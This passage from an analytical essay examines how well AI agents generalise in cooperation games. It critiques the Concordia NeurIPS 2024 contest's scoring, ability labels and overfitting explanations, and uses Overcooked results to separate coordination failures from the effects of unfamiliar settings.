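Language models could in principle transfer much further than these small networks, because they can use the written rules of a new game and already contain a good deal of knowledge about people. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at NeurIPS 2024 that tested how well language-model agents could cooperate. The 25 teams that submitted final entries all had to use Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, so they competed only on the software around it, such as prompts, memory and calculations.

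The contest had five games played in ordinary language. Players chose a pub with friends, haggled over fruit, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, or took part in a reality show based on classic dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. A program called the Game Master determined the result of each action and reported it to the players.

Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 others. These used the same five games but changed the place, the period, the number of players and the other players' strategies. The test therefore covered new opponents in new versions of those games, but no new games.

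The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five of the 25 reliably beat a baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. If none were truly better than the baseline, we would expect fewer than one to beat it by that much by chance, so a few teams' software probably did help.

The average of 0.426 doesn't mean that the agents achieved 43% of what they could have. Suppose a worker would score 1 if everyone went on strike, but the others won't strike whatever she does, so the best she can get is 0.4. An agent that scores 0.4 in her place has made the best possible choice, yet it looks as if it has failed to cooperate. Its regret, which is the difference between the best score it could have got and the score it did get, would be zero.

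Smith and colleagues also labelled the abilities each game was supposed to require. They estimate that demands such as persuasion, negotiation and coordination each lowered the average agent's score by 10 to 20 percentage points. But in their description of the games, only the pub game has the label "coordination" and only the reality show has "convention following". If agents did badly in the pub game for some other reason, the coordination label would still appear to lower their scores. Every game except haggling has the label "persuasion", so the effect of persuasion is also hard to separate from whatever made haggling different.

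The agents with the highest ratings then played each other. The winner had ranked fourth, but its rating was only 24 points below the leader's. Under the Elo system, the higher-rated player should win about 53% of the time with a gap of this size. The winner's rise to first place is therefore poor evidence that it adapted better to strong opponents.

### Higher scores in development

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the low final scores may reflect overfitting to particular scenarios rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. A team that keeps changing its prompts until the public scores improve may end up with instructions that work only in those scenarios.

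The held-out scenarios may also have been harder. The organisers designed the background players in the public scenarios to reward cooperation, but some in the final test did not reward it. An agent that always cooperated would have lost points against them even if its developers had never tuned it to the public scenarios. Running an untuned agent, such as the rational-agent baseline, on both sets would help separate difficulty from overfitting. If its score fell as much as the teams' scores did, difficulty would be the better explanation.

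Either way, scores in development poorly predicted performance a few weeks later in versions of the same games. Anyone who used premise 4 to predict the final results from the public ones would often have been too optimistic.

### Separating the explanations

An agent may do badly in a new scenario because its underlying model is weak, because the rules or setting are unfamiliar, or because it models other players poorly. Separating these explanations takes a set of comparisons rather than one total score. Kang and colleagues' Overcooked results allow some of these comparisons because they include scores for agents paired with copies of themselves and with new partners. The self-play agents trained in the kitchen where they played, while CEC trained in generated kitchens.

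| Kitchen | Self-play, copies | Self-play, new partners | CEC, copies | CEC, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 |

Self-play agents could clearly cook in these kitchens, so their low scores with new partners are mostly failures to coordinate. Most of CEC's shortfall, by contrast, has little to do with unfamiliar partners. In Counter Circuit, CEC scored 76 points less with copies of itself than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves, and it lost only another 30 when its partner changed. The pattern is similar in the other three kitchens.

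The unfamiliar kitchen may not account for all 76 points, because an agent trained in many kitchens may be worse in all of them than one that specialises. Testing CEC in kitchens it trained in would show how much it loses from novelty alone. The comparison also supports Jha and colleagues' main idea, because in every row, with new partners, CEC did better in a new kitchen than self-play did in a kitchen it knew.

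The Concordia results can't be broken down in the same way. Smith and colleagues report that the language model sometimes produced meaningless output, lost track of its goals or behaved selfishly, and an agent with these problems may do badly with any partner. But every team used the same model in development and in the final test, so the model's weakness alone can't explain why scores fell in the final test.

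Rerunning the entries with a stronger model would help separate these possibilities. Suppose an agent scored 0.6 in development and 0.4 in the final test. If a stronger model raised both scores by 0.2, the gap would remain, and overfitted instructions or harder scenarios would be the likely cause. If the stronger model scored 0.8 on both, the original model was probably too weak to cope with the changes. Smith and colleagues tested only one model, Gemma 2, because of limited computing power. Gemma 2 is far behind the frontier models of late 2026, so the study's average score is weak evidence of how those models would do.

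Newer experiments with language models give partial evidence. The MindGames competition included stronger models, but teams in its Generalization Track knew the games in advance. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 made much better choices when Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent actually believed, which suggests that its main difficulty was inferring those beliefs. The same comparison would work in an unfamiliar game.

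A researcher could invent a game with new rules and have a model play it with copies of itself, then with unfamiliar partners, and then with the same partners after being given a description of their strategies. Suppose the model scored 90, 50 and 85. These scores would show that it could play the game and use information about its partners, so most of the loss with unfamiliar partners would come from failing to work out their strategies. If it scored 20 in all three tests, the researcher would first need to check whether it understood the rules.
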